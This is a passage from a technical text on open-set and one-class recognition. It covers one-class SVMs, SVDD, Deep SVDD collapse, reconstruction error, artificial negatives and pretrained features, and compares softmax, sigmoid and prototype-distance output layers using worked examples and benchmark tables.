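Papers that use a "calibrated threshold" do not always give such a clear rule for choosing it. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) sets aside a proper validation set of known-class samples and stand-ins for unknowns, then selects the threshold that maximises "the Open-Set Classification Rate (OSCR) or AUROC". Both metrics are areas under curves, so their values do not depend on the threshold. The choice must therefore rest on some balance between the two kinds of error that cannot be identified from the metrics' names.

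Bahavan and colleagues decline to use operational open-set accuracy. They argue that the stand-ins for unknown classes often come from another dataset, so the threshold has little to do with the real border between known and unknown classes. They are right that the result depends on both the quality of the score and the choice of stand-ins. But anyone who deploys a classifier also depends on stand-ins to set the threshold, and a measure that removes this dependence does not show its consequences.

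In the P2 test, the known classes are 30 breeds of hunting dog, the known unknowns are 31 other hunting breeds, and the unknowns are other four-legged animals. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had an additional output for known unknowns, scoring both by the largest known-class softmax probability. The network with the additional output had a larger open-set area (68.5 against 64.9 per cent) but a much lower operational accuracy (65.2 against 76.4 per cent). This was probably because the validation set contained the same 31 breeds that the network had learned to reject, so a low threshold seemed enough to reject unknowns. With the largest logit as the score, the same network's operational accuracy was 79.7 per cent.

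## Learning to recognise a single class

A one-class recogniser must learn the boundary of a class using only examples from inside it. The task arises when examples from outside the class are rare, expensive or too varied to collect. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, give the example of monitoring a machine for faults. Measurements of normal operation are plentiful, but most possible faults have never occurred, and waiting for them could be costly or dangerous.

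Ordinary training fails on such data because a classifier that accepts everything fits them perfectly. With one class, the softmax probability is $e^{g}/e^{g} = 1$ for any logit $g$, so the cross-entropy loss is zero before training starts and its gradient changes no weights. The logistic function, which turns a single logit into the probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, does not help much. If the training set holds only the two watermelons from the fruit example and the logit is $wx + b$ for an object of $x$ kilograms, setting $w = 0$ and $b = 10$ gives a loss of 0.00005 on each watermelon. A larger $b$ brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. With $w = 0$ the output does not depend on $x$, so the recogniser also accepts apples and 50 kg objects.

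Examples of a second class would prevent this by adding a loss for wrong acceptances. Classical one-class methods instead penalise the size of the accepted region.

### The one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, use the origin as a stand-in for the missing class. Their method maps each input $x$ to a point $\phi(x)$ in a space of many dimensions. It then looks for a flat border with most of the training examples on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For $n$ training examples, the problem is

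$$\min_{w,\,\rho,\,\xi}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \phi(x_i) \geq \rho - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \geq 0 .$$

The recogniser accepts $x$ if $w \cdot \phi(x) \geq \rho$. The slack $\xi_i$ is the amount by which training example $i$ falls short of the threshold $\rho$, and the last term of the objective penalises it. The border lies at distance $\rho / \|w\|$ from the origin, so the first two terms push it towards the examples.

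Nobody has to compute $\phi$ itself, because the solution depends only on dot products, which a kernel function supplies. With the common Gaussian kernel, the score of a new input is

$$w \cdot \phi(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha_i \geq 0 ,$$

a sum of bumps of width $\sigma$ centred on training examples. Far from all of them the score is close to zero, so the recogniser rejects the 50 kg object. The radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues analysed lose their confidence far from the data for the same reason.

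The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the share of training examples that the recogniser rejects. To see why, hold $w$ fixed and raise the threshold $\rho$ by a small amount. The term $-\rho$ falls by that amount, while the slack of every example already below the threshold rises by it. If there are $m$ such examples, the objective changes at the rate

$$-1 + \frac{m}{\nu n} .$$

The rate is negative as long as $m < \nu n$, so raising the threshold lowers the objective until $\nu n$ examples lie below it. At the optimum, at most a share $\nu$ of the training examples lies strictly below the threshold, and at least a share $\nu$ lies on or below it. With 1,000 examples and $\nu = 0.05$, the recogniser rejects at most 50, and usually close to 50. The user can therefore choose the rejection rate directly, at least on the training set.

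### A ball instead of a plane

David Tax and Robert Duin developed a close relative, support vector data description (SVDD), which they first presented in 1999 and returned to in a 2004 paper. It looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the mapped examples. With centre $c$ and radius $R$, the problem is

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\ R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(x_i) - c\|^2 \leq R^2 + \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \geq 0 .$$

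The recogniser rejects whatever falls outside the ball, and $\nu$ has the same meaning as before, by the same argument applied to $R^2$. With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods are equivalent because every mapped point has length 1. Therefore $\|\phi(x) - c\|^2 = 1 - 2\,c \cdot \phi(x) + \|c\|^2$, and a mapped point is closer to $c$ when its dot product with $c$ is larger.

Neither method has a good way to choose the kernel width $\sigma$ from one class. A wide kernel produces a smooth, roughly round region, while a narrow one produces a separate region around each example. Both recognisers can reject 5 per cent of the training set, but the one with the narrow kernel will reject far more new members of the known class, and the one with the wide kernel will accept far more unknowns. Khan and Madden attribute the difficulty to the data, because examples from one class can be used to estimate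 how many known-class inputs the recogniser rejects, but not how many unknowns it accepts. They also report the objection that giving the origin a special role amounts to assuming something about where the unknowns lie.

Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, replaced the missing examples of unknown inputs with random points spread evenly around the known class. The share of these points that a recogniser accepts estimates the volume of its accepted region, which is close to measuring open space risk by experiment. Among recognisers that reject the same share of the known class, one can then choose the one with the smallest accepted region.

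The method works only in few dimensions. If the random points fill a cube, a ball that touches all the cube's sides contains 0.25 per cent of them in 10 dimensions but about 2 in $10^{14}$ in 30 dimensions, so the recogniser would accept almost none of the points, however loose its border. Tax and Duin therefore drew the points from a ball, which Khan and Madden report as feasible for up to 30 dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in that many dimensions shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth leaves less than $10^{-140}$ of its volume.

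### Deep SVDD and the collapse to a point

Kernel methods have two further drawbacks for images. Their cost grows at least with the square of the number of examples, and they usually need somebody to design suitable features first. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, proposed Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to produce the features and fit them into a ball at the same time. The network has no output layer for classes. Its feature vector $f(x)$ should lie close to a fixed centre $c$, and the simpler of two versions minimises

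$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|f(x_i) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \|W^l\|^2 ,$$

where the $W^l$ are the weight matrices of the layers and the second term keeps them small. The other version, with a soft boundary, has a radius and a parameter $\nu$:

$$R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\ \|f(x_i) - c\|^2 - R^2\} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l} \|W^l\|^2 .$$

In both versions, the squared distance from $f(x)$ to $c$ measures how unfamiliar the input is, and its negative serves as a familiarity score.

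A network that maps every input to $c$ accepts every input, just like the constant "yes". Training examples and unknowns are then all at distance zero from $c$. A useful network would map only the known class to $c$, but its loss on the training examples would be no lower. Ruff and colleagues call this failure hypersphere collapse and identify design choices that make it easy.

If training can move the centre $c$, an optimal solution is to set all weights to zero and place $c$ at the resulting constant output. Deep SVDD therefore fixes $c$ at the mean of the feature vectors that the network produces before Deep SVDD training, and ensures that $c$ differs from the output of a network with zero weights. Even with a fixed centre, offsets (bias terms) allow a collapse, because training can set one layer's weights to zero and use its offset to pass a constant to later layers, which then map it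 to $c$.

A network with one weight and one offset, $f(x) = wx + b$, shows the difference. Suppose the training inputs are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, $c = 1$, and there is no penalty on the weights. Setting $w = 0$ and $b = 1$ gives a distance of zero for every input, including 5. Without the offset, the best weight is $w = 0.993$, which gives squared distances of at most 0.011 for the training inputs and 15.7 for the input 5.

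Bounded activation functions can restore the missing offset. The logistic function, for example, never exceeds 1. If some input to a logistic unit is positive for all the data, a very large weight on it makes the unit output almost exactly 1 every time, and the next layer can use this constant as an offset. A ReLU has no upper bound, so a large weight does not make its positive outputs constant in this way. Ruff and colleagues therefore recommend activations such as the ReLU, in addition to removing all offsets.

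This blocks only one route to collapse. In a fully connected network, a pixel with the same non-zero value in every image would still act as an offset. Leaving out offsets may also produce worse features, according to *OneFlow* (2020). *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) instead adds regularising terms to the loss, one of which injects noise through a cross-entropy loss, so that the network can keep its offsets and bounded activations. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) described preventing collapse as a recurring question, and *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among the weaknesses of Deep SVDD. The second weakness it lists is that Deep SVDD sets the centre and radius by rules of thumb instead of optimising them with the network.

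Far from the data, the linear growth of a ReLU network's outputs drives softmax confidence towards one, but it helps Deep SVDD if the network has not collapsed. As an input moves away from the data, the distance between its output and $c$ grows without limit unless all the outputs stop changing, so Deep SVDD will usually reject very remote inputs.

Unknowns in real images are rarely that different from the known class, and Deep SVDD did not handle them well. Ruff and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, with 5,000 images, and used the other nine classes as unknowns. The simpler version of Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of 64.8 per cent over the ten classes, the same as the kernel method. With birds as the known class it scored 50.8 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The kernel method did better on frogs and deer, perhaps because those photographs have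 similar colours overall, which a network built around local patterns may miss. It also had a small unfair advantage, since Ruff and colleagues chose its kernel width using a tenth of the test images. On MNIST digits, Deep SVDD did better, averaging 94.8 per cent against 91.3.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder avoids the constant "yes" because it must reconstruct its input, which is harder than mapping every input to one point. One half of the network compresses the input $x$ to a short code, the other half produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the code, and training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. A constant output would reconstruct most training images badly. The hope is that a network trained only on dogs will reconstruct trucks poorly, so that a large error identifies an unknown.

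An autoencoder trained on dogs needs the right amount of compression. It can copy any input if there is no compression, so it reconstructs trucks as well as dogs, but too much compression removes the differences between individual dogs. A one-class training set contains nothing to indicate the right amount. In the CIFAR-10 test by Ruff and colleagues, the autoencoder averaged 59.4 per cent, below Deep SVDD.

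Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe both failures geometrically. Suppose the known data lie on the horizontal and vertical axes of a plane. A linear network that reproduces $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ must also reproduce their sum, $(1, 1)$, so this point has zero reconstruction error even though it is on neither axis and is therefore an unknown. A nonlinear network can avoid this, but training on reconstruction alone does not require it to. Yamaç and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder whose known data are the digits 4, 5 and 7. It may be able to assemble a close match to a handwritten 1 from parts of these digits, and so reproduce the 1 almost unchanged.

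Their remedy is to give the network a disturbed copy $\tilde{x}$ of each training input and train it on an additional loss,

$$d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\{0,\ \alpha\, d(\tilde{x}, x) - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\} ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is now the reconstruction from $\tilde{x}$, $d$ is a distance and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If the disturbance has size 1 and $\alpha = 1$, a network that copies its input has a loss of 2, and one that restores the original has a loss of 0. Yamaç and colleagues prove guarantees only for the disturbances sampled in training. If no disturbance makes a 4 look more like a 1, the weakness may remain.

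### Artificial negatives

A disturbed copy of a training example can also serve as an example of what to reject. This makes the problem ordinary two-class classification again, and a network that always answers "yes" then has a high loss. The negatives are hard to place, however. If they are random noise, the network rejects them easily and learns little about the border, but if they are too close to the data, it learns to reject the known class.

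*DROCC* (2020) searches for useful negatives during training. For a network with a single logit $g(x)$ and a two-class loss $\ell$, its objective is, apart from a penalty on the weights,

$$\min_{g} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \ell\big(g(x_i), +1\big) + \mu \max_{r \,\leq\, \|\tilde{x} - x_i\| \,\leq\, \gamma r} \ell\big(g(\tilde{x}), -1\big) \Big] .$$

Each training example has a shell around it with inner radius $r$ and outer radius $\gamma r$. The method uses a few steps of gradient ascent to search the shell for the point that the network accepts most readily, then a step of gradient descent to train the network to reject that point and accept the original example. These two stages alternate, so the negative examples move as the decision boundary moves.

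The method assumes that the known class occupies a thin, low-dimensional surface in the input space, so that a step of length $r$ in most directions leaves the class. But *DROCC* searches for the worst direction, which may run along the surface to another valid example of a dog. Strictly, each negative should be at least $r$ from every training example, but to save computation *DROCC* checks only the distance from one of them. The choice of $r$ therefore largely determines where the class ends, much as the kernel width does for the support vector machine.

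*DROCC* also has an extension that uses a few real negatives when they are available, similar to outlier training for several classes. Kardan and Stanley instead represented a single class with several output units that compete for it.

### Features learned elsewhere

The largest improvement came from not learning the features from the known class at all. A network pretrained on a large and varied collection of images already produces feature vectors in which a dog is closer to other dogs than to a truck. With the weights of that network frozen, a recogniser needs only the feature vectors of the known examples and a distance to the nearest one:

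$$d(x) = \min_{i}\ \left( 1 - \frac{f(x) \cdot f(x_i)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|f(x_i)\|} \right) .$$

Collapse cannot occur here because nothing is trained. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same distance to small patches of an image. It stores the feature vectors of all patches from a few defect-free images, then compares each patch of a new image with its nearest stored match. These comparisons also show where a defect lies.

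Park, Seo and Kim (2025), in *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks*, compare several methods that build on pretrained networks. Transformaly combines pretrained features with the disagreement between a pretrained "teacher" network and a "student" trained to imitate it on the known class. GeneralAD creates artificial negatives by adding noise to pretrained features, then trains a small network to tell them from the originals. Park and colleagues train two students of a DINOv2 teacher, one to imitate the teacher's summary of the whole image and the other to reconstruct its patch features.

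The table lists their AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 below the averages from Ruff and colleagues. In the last column, the known data consist of five of the ten classes, pooled without class labels.

| Method | Pretrained on other images | One known class | Five classes pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | No | 59.4% | – |
| Kernel one-class method | No | 64.8% | – |
| Deep SVDD | No | 64.8% | – |
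| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| Transformaly | Yes | 98.3% | 93.6% |
| GeneralAD | Yes | 99.3% | 93.9% |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | 99.3% | 97.8% |

Scores on the test with one known class have reached 99.3 per cent, which leaves little room to distinguish methods. Pooling five classes makes the test harder, but the scores in that column differ partly because the methods use different pretrained networks. When Park and colleagues ran Transformaly with the DINOv2 network they had used, its score rose from 93.6 to 98.2 per cent, slightly above their own method's.

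Pretrained features also have to suit the kind of unknown input. PatchCore, which compares patches, had an AUROC of 99.2 per cent on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured products with small defects, but only 64.1 per cent on one-class CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour method in the table did better than PatchCore on CIFAR-10 but worse on MVTec-AD, at 90.2 per cent. A scratch changes a few patches but hardly affects a summary of the whole image. Comparing patches is less useful for telling a cat from a dog, because their patches of fur may look much alike.

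### Whether the recogniser saw only one class

The networks behind the 64.8 and 97.7 per cent results differ in size and prior training, so the jump does not show that researchers found a much better way to learn from one class. The Deep SVDD network had three convolutional layers and was trained on 5,000 images of one class. The networks in the lower half of the table are much larger and had processed a huge range of photographs before being given the known class. ImageNet, on which Park and colleagues say their teacher was pretrained, includes dogs, cats, birds, ships and trucks. For these networks, "one class" describes only the examples that define what to accept, because the earlier photographs also shaped the features.

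Several results suggest that these methods owe most of their accuracy to pretraining. Park and colleagues' score on the five pooled classes fell from 97.8 to 93.3 per cent when they used a smaller DINOv2 network. On MVTec-AD, their method reached 92.6 per cent with a single defect-free example of each product. One photograph cannot show how much defect-free examples vary, so the pretrained features must already contain much of that information. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) compared many pretrained networks and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy, measured by training one linear layer on the frozen features, also tended to detect anomalies better ($R^2 = 0.91$).

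This does not matter to somebody who wants to detect unusual photographs of everyday objects, because the pretrained network is available and works. But the CIFAR-10 scores may not carry over to medical scans or sensor readings. Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, is a mild example of unfamiliar material. On it, the method of Park and colleagues scored 94.7 per cent with one known class and 88.3 per cent with several pooled, against 99.3 and 97.8 on CIFAR-10. This comparison is only suggestive, because the clothes may simply be harder to tell apart. A cleaner test would leave the unknown classes out of the pretraining data.

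Where no suitable pretrained network exists, the older problems are still open, and the 2026 work on collapse and on reconstruction error addresses them.

### Choosing ν for a tolerable number of false alarms

Suppose a factory photographs 2,000 parts a day, nearly all of them good, and its inspectors have time to re-examine 20 good parts a day that the recogniser rejects by mistake. The tolerable false alarm rate is $20/2{,}000 = 1$ per cent, so the natural choice for a one-class support vector machine is $\nu = 0.01$. If the recogniser is trained on 5,000 photographs, it will reject at most 50 of those.

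If the engineers suspect that 0.5 per cent of the training photographs show faulty parts, $\nu$ must cover those too. That would be 25 faulty parts, plus about 50 good ones (1 per cent of the remaining 4,975), so $\nu$ should be $75/5{,}000 = 0.015$. This assumes that the faulty parts are among the 75 that the recogniser rejects, which is likely only if they look unusual. The training set must also be large enough. With 50 photographs and $\nu = 0.01$, $\nu n$ is 0.5, so the recogniser cannot reject any of them, and the most unusual good part in the set determines the border.

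The bound applies to the training photographs, which also determined the shape of the border, and the recogniser usually rejects a larger share of new good parts. The engineers should therefore test it on, say, 1,000 good parts that it has not seen. At a true rate of 1 per cent they would expect about 10 rejections, and anything from 4 to 16 would be normal. If the recogniser rejects 24, the factory should expect nearly 50 false alarms a day. Lowering $\nu$, widening the kernel or lowering the threshold alone would reduce the false alarms. The nearest-neighbour method has no $\nu$, but the engineers can set its threshold at the distance that 1 per cent of the unseen good parts exceed. They should not use the training parts for this, because each is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero.

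None of these steps measures how many faulty parts the recogniser accepts. The factory needs to test it on faulty parts to find out, and a small sample is not enough. Even if the recogniser rejects all of 30 faulty parts chosen at random, it could still accept nearly 10 per cent of such parts.

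## Choosing the output layer: softmax, independent outputs and distances

A one-class recogniser compares an input only with the class it was trained on. A classifier for several known classes also has to compare the classes with one another, which is all a softmax does. Other output layers measure how well the input fits each class separately. Researchers have tried them, hoping to reject more unknown inputs without losing accuracy on the known classes.

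### Sigmoids in place of the softmax

Suppose a network with three classes computes the logits −4, −5 and −6. Instead of using the softmax, the network can apply the logistic function, or *sigmoid*, written $\sigma(g)$, to each logit separately.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −4 | −5 | −6 |
| Softmax | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Independent sigmoids | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

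Raising all three logits by 6, from −4, −5 and −6 to 2, 1 and 0, raises the sigmoids to 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. This is because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. A threshold of 0.5 on the largest sigmoid therefore rejects the input with low logits and accepts the one with high logits, while no threshold on the softmax probability can separate the two.

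The common level is informative only if training has given it a meaning. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for logit $i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. *One-versus-rest* training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no problem and adds up the losses:

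$$L_{\text{OVR}} = -\log \sigma(g_y) - \sum_{i \neq y} \log\big(1 - \sigma(g_i)\big) .$$

The gradient for logit $i$ is now $\sigma(g_i) - y_i$, which does not depend on the other logits. If the input in the table belongs to class 1, the softmax loss raises the class 1 logit and lowers the other two. The one-versus-rest loss raises the class 1 logit about three times as strongly and barely changes the others, because they are already low.

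Jang and Kim (2021), in *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning*, argue that each sigmoid unit learns to reject whatever differs from its class, so all the units can independently reject an unknown input. But every training example belongs to some class, so training never includes an input for which all the outputs should be low. A unit with a linear logit also accepts half of the feature space. In the fruit example, a watermelon unit $\sigma(2(x - 2.75))$ gives the 50 kg object a probability of about $1 - 10^{-41}$, as the softmax did. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) replaces each unit with a small network that has its own hidden layer, which allows a curved border around the class.

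### Thresholds for each class

*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) uses one-versus-rest training to classify documents by topic. It rejects a document if the probability of every class $i$ is below its threshold $t_i$. Otherwise it chooses the most probable class.

A threshold of 0.5 leaves a gap between the border and most of the training examples, and unknowns can fall into that gap. DOC therefore raises the threshold where the training data allow it. It takes the probabilities that the training examples of class $i$ receive for their own class and treats them as the lower half of a bell curve with its peak at 1. It adds a mirror image $2 - p$ for each probability $p$, computes the standard deviation $s_i$, and sets

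$$t_i = \max(0.5,\ 1 - 3 s_i) .$$

If class A has four training examples with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, then $s_A = 0.057$ and the threshold is 0.83. If class B has probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the formula gives $1 - 3 s_B = 0.31$, so the threshold stays at 0.5. The class that is harder to recognise gets the looser threshold. DOC therefore accepts an input with probabilities of 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B because it passes B's threshold, but labels it A, the class with the higher probability, even though 0.80 is below A's threshold.

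Shu and colleagues tested DOC on messages from 20 newsgroups after training it on only some of the topics. They compared it with OpenMax, which adjusts the logits of a trained softmax network. The figures are macro-F1 scores, with "unknown" counted as an additional class.

| Topics seen in training | OpenMax | DOC, all thresholds 0.5 | DOC, fitted thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
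| 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| 100% | 91.9 (plain softmax) | 92.6 | 92.6 |

Fitted thresholds helped most when unknowns made up most of the test, and slightly hurt performance when three quarters of the topics were known. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) likewise reports that these thresholds improve rejection significantly but may lower performance on known classes. The table does not show how much of DOC's advantage comes from the sigmoids, because it does not include a softmax network with a simple threshold.

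### An implied probability of "none"

Independent sigmoids do not form a probability distribution over the classes, as *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) points out. The values 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 sum to 2.11. Cheng and colleagues convert them into one with Dempster–Shafer theory, a set of rules for combining evidence. In effect, they treat the $K$ yes-or-no answers as independent, keep only the combinations with one "yes" or none, and rescale these to sum to one. Since $\sigma(g)/(1-\sigma(g)) = e^{g}$, the result is

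$$p_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{g_j}}, \qquad p_{\text{none}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{g_j}} .$$

This is a softmax with one more logit, fixed at 0. Unlike a trained "unknown" output, it needs no examples of unknowns. For example, $p_{\text{none}}$ is 0.97 when the logits are −4, −5 and −6, and 0.08 when they are 2, 1 and 0.

The classifier rejects an input as novel if $p_{\text{none}}$ is at least as large as every $p_i$. This happens exactly when no logit exceeds 0, or equivalently when no sigmoid exceeds 0.5, so the novelty rule is the same as DOC's with plain thresholds. The framework adds a way to reject ambiguous inputs. For example, logits of 3, 3 and −5 give two sigmoids of 0.95, and DOC would accept the input with either threshold from the example above. The combined probabilities are only 0.49 for each of the two classes, so the classifier can use a second threshold to reject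 the input as ambiguous.

Cheng and colleagues describe three difficulties with one-versus-rest training. With 500 equally common classes, each unit receives 499 negative examples for every positive one. The separate losses do not directly reward ranking the correct class above the others. And sigmoids flatten at extreme logits, where gradients can vanish. This last problem is smaller than it sounds, because the gradient $\sigma(g_i) - y_i$ vanishes only when the unit is already right. Their remedy is a hybrid loss,

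$$\beta\, L_{\text{OVR}} + (1 - \beta)(-\log p_y) ,$$

with $\beta = 0.95$ on CIFAR and 0.8 on ImageNet. Their experiments combine this loss with distances.

### Softmax and sigmoids under test-time adaptation

Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, compared the two outputs under *test-time adaptation*, which keeps updating a network after deployment using unlabelled test inputs, for example when noise has degraded the images. Tent, a simple method, adjusts the network's normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

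Adapting the network this way is risky when the test data include unknowns. Softmax entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability, so Tent also makes the network more confident that an unknown belongs to a known class. With sigmoids, the entropy is also low when every output is near zero, so adaptation can lower it by pushing all of an unknown's outputs closer to zero, which favors rejection.

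Li and Shelhamer took a network trained on CIFAR-10, replaced the softmax with sigmoids, and retrained only the last layer. Accuracy on clean images was 93.90 per cent, against 93.91 for the original network. Without retraining, it was 89.28 per cent. That drop is odd because a sigmoid keeps the logits in the same order. Rounding may have contributed, since a computer stores the sigmoids of large logits as exactly 1.

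They then tested the networks on 15 kinds of image corruption at the highest of five severities. Half of each batch of 200 images came from CIFAR-10 and half from unknown classes with the same corruption. The unknowns were either house numbers from SVHN or images from CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10. Besides Tent, they used SAR, which skips inputs with high entropy or unstable gradients. In the table, all figures are percentages, "accuracy" is closed-set accuracy, and "area" is the area under the open-set curve.

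| Adaptation | Output | Accuracy (SVHN) | AUROC (SVHN) | Area (SVHN) | Accuracy (CIFAR-100) | AUROC (CIFAR-100) | Area (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax | 81.7 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 68.3 |
| None | Sigmoids | 81.5 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
| Tent | Softmax | 85.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 | 87.2 | 77.0 | 70.6 |
| Tent | Sigmoids | 85.1 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.4 |
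| SAR | Softmax | 85.5 | 80.9 | 73.3 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 73.6 |
| SAR | Sigmoids | 84.9 | 83.4 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 81.8 | 75.0 |

In every pair, sigmoids lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points and improved both measures of rejection. The largest gain in AUROC, 13 points for Tent with house numbers, came mostly from adaptation damaging the softmax network. Without adaptation, the gains were 2.7 and 0.8 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for using sigmoids in a network that stays fixed, although training the whole network with sigmoids might have given a different result.

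Li and Shelhamer also measured the rates of correct classification and correct rejection at a single threshold, which they chose to maximise the average of the two. Tuning it on four other kinds of corruption gave the same threshold as tuning it on the test corruptions. When they used Tent, with house numbers as the unknowns and the largest probability as the score, the softmax network classified 74.8 per cent of the known images correctly and rejected 49.2 per cent of the unknowns. With sigmoids, the rates were 69.9 and 79.7 per cent. With CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, they were 78.2 and 52.8 per cent for the softmax, and 73.3 and 69.3 per cent for sigmoids.

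With entropy as the score, the advantage disappeared. For house numbers, the average of the two rates was 65.0 per cent for the softmax and 61.4 per cent for sigmoids. The three-logit example suggests a reason. The entropy of the sigmoids is 0.12 for the logits −4, −5 and −6, and 0.69 for 2, 1 and 0. Low entropy is normally treated as a sign of familiarity, so the input that every unit rejects is scored as more familiar.

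UniEnt, designed for adaptation with unknowns, lowers entropy on inputs that seem known and raises it on the rest. Its AUROC was 87.2 per cent with house numbers, well above Tent with sigmoids, but the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-100.

Sigmoids reduce accuracy more on larger problems. On corrupted images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they lowered accuracy without adaptation from 18.2 to 15.1 per cent. AUROC rose only from 43.5 to 46.0, both worse than chance. On paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, sigmoids lowered Tent's accuracy from 41.0 to 33.3 per cent. AUROC rose from 51.4 to 56.6, but the area under the open-set curve fell from 29.2 to 24.4 because the better rejection did not make up for the extra misclassifications.

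Sigmoids made adaptation less sensitive to the share of unknowns. As that share rose from 25 to 75 per cent of each ImageNet batch, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6 to 18.4 per cent with the softmax, but only from 26.2 to 24.9 per cent with sigmoids. Li and Shelhamer had to retune SAR for sigmoids, so the Tent results are the cleaner comparison. Both outputs took about 175 milliseconds to compute per batch.

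### Distances to class prototypes

A distance layer gives each class a centre, or *prototype*, in feature space and measures how far the feature vector lies from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, train the prototypes $m_i$ together with the network. With one prototype per class, the probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma \|f(x) - m_i\|^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma \|f(x) - m_j\|^2}} ,$$

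where $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to distance. The loss is $-\log p_y + \lambda \|f(x) - m_y\|^2$, and its second term, the *prototype loss*, draws each feature vector towards its own prototype.

These probabilities have the same weakness as an ordinary softmax. Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers*, expand the squared distance:

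$$\|f(x) - m_i\|^2 = \|f(x)\|^2 - 2\, m_i \cdot f(x) + \|m_i\|^2 .$$

The term $\|f(x)\|^2$ is the same for every class, so the softmax cancels it, leaving a linear layer with weights $2\gamma m_i$ and offsets $-\gamma \|m_i\|^2$. Suppose the feature vector is a single number, the prototypes are 0 and 4, and $\gamma = 1$. A feature of 4 gets a probability of about $1 - 10^{-7}$ for the nearer class, and a feature of 20 gets one even closer to 1. Only the distance to the nearer prototype, which is 0 for the first feature and 16 for the second, shows that 20 is unfamiliar.

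Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by training on MNIST digits and using CIFAR-10 photographs as unknowns. Each row shows one threshold.

| Score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 99.1% | 25.2% |
| Softmax probability | 97.6% | 57.5% |
| Softmax probability | 75.5% | 98.0% |
| Prototype probability | 99.4% | 87.1% |
| Prototype probability | 98.7% | 99.5% |
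| Prototype distance | 98.1% | 100% |
| Prototype distance | 99.2% | 99.99% |

The prototype probability did much better than the ordinary one even though their forms are equivalent, so much of the improvement probably comes from the prototype loss, which makes the classes more compact. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because photographs are easy to tell from digits and the softmax network was a weak baseline. The ordinary network of Dhamija and colleagues did far better on the same pair of datasets.

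Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati (2020), in *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks*, report a similar contrast with digits as the known classes and faces as the unknown inputs. A probability computed from distances accepted 96.7 per cent of the digits and rejected 98.75 per cent of the faces, compared with 77.95 and 64.5 per cent for the ordinary probability. They attribute the gain to distance, but their probabilities also sum to one, so the term common to all classes cancels here too, and the gain must come from the different weights and scale.

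### Distances with independent outputs

Applying a sigmoid to each distance keeps the common term. Cheng and colleagues use the logit

$$g_i(x) = -\xi\big(\|f(x) - \mu_i\|^2 - \tau_i\big) ,$$

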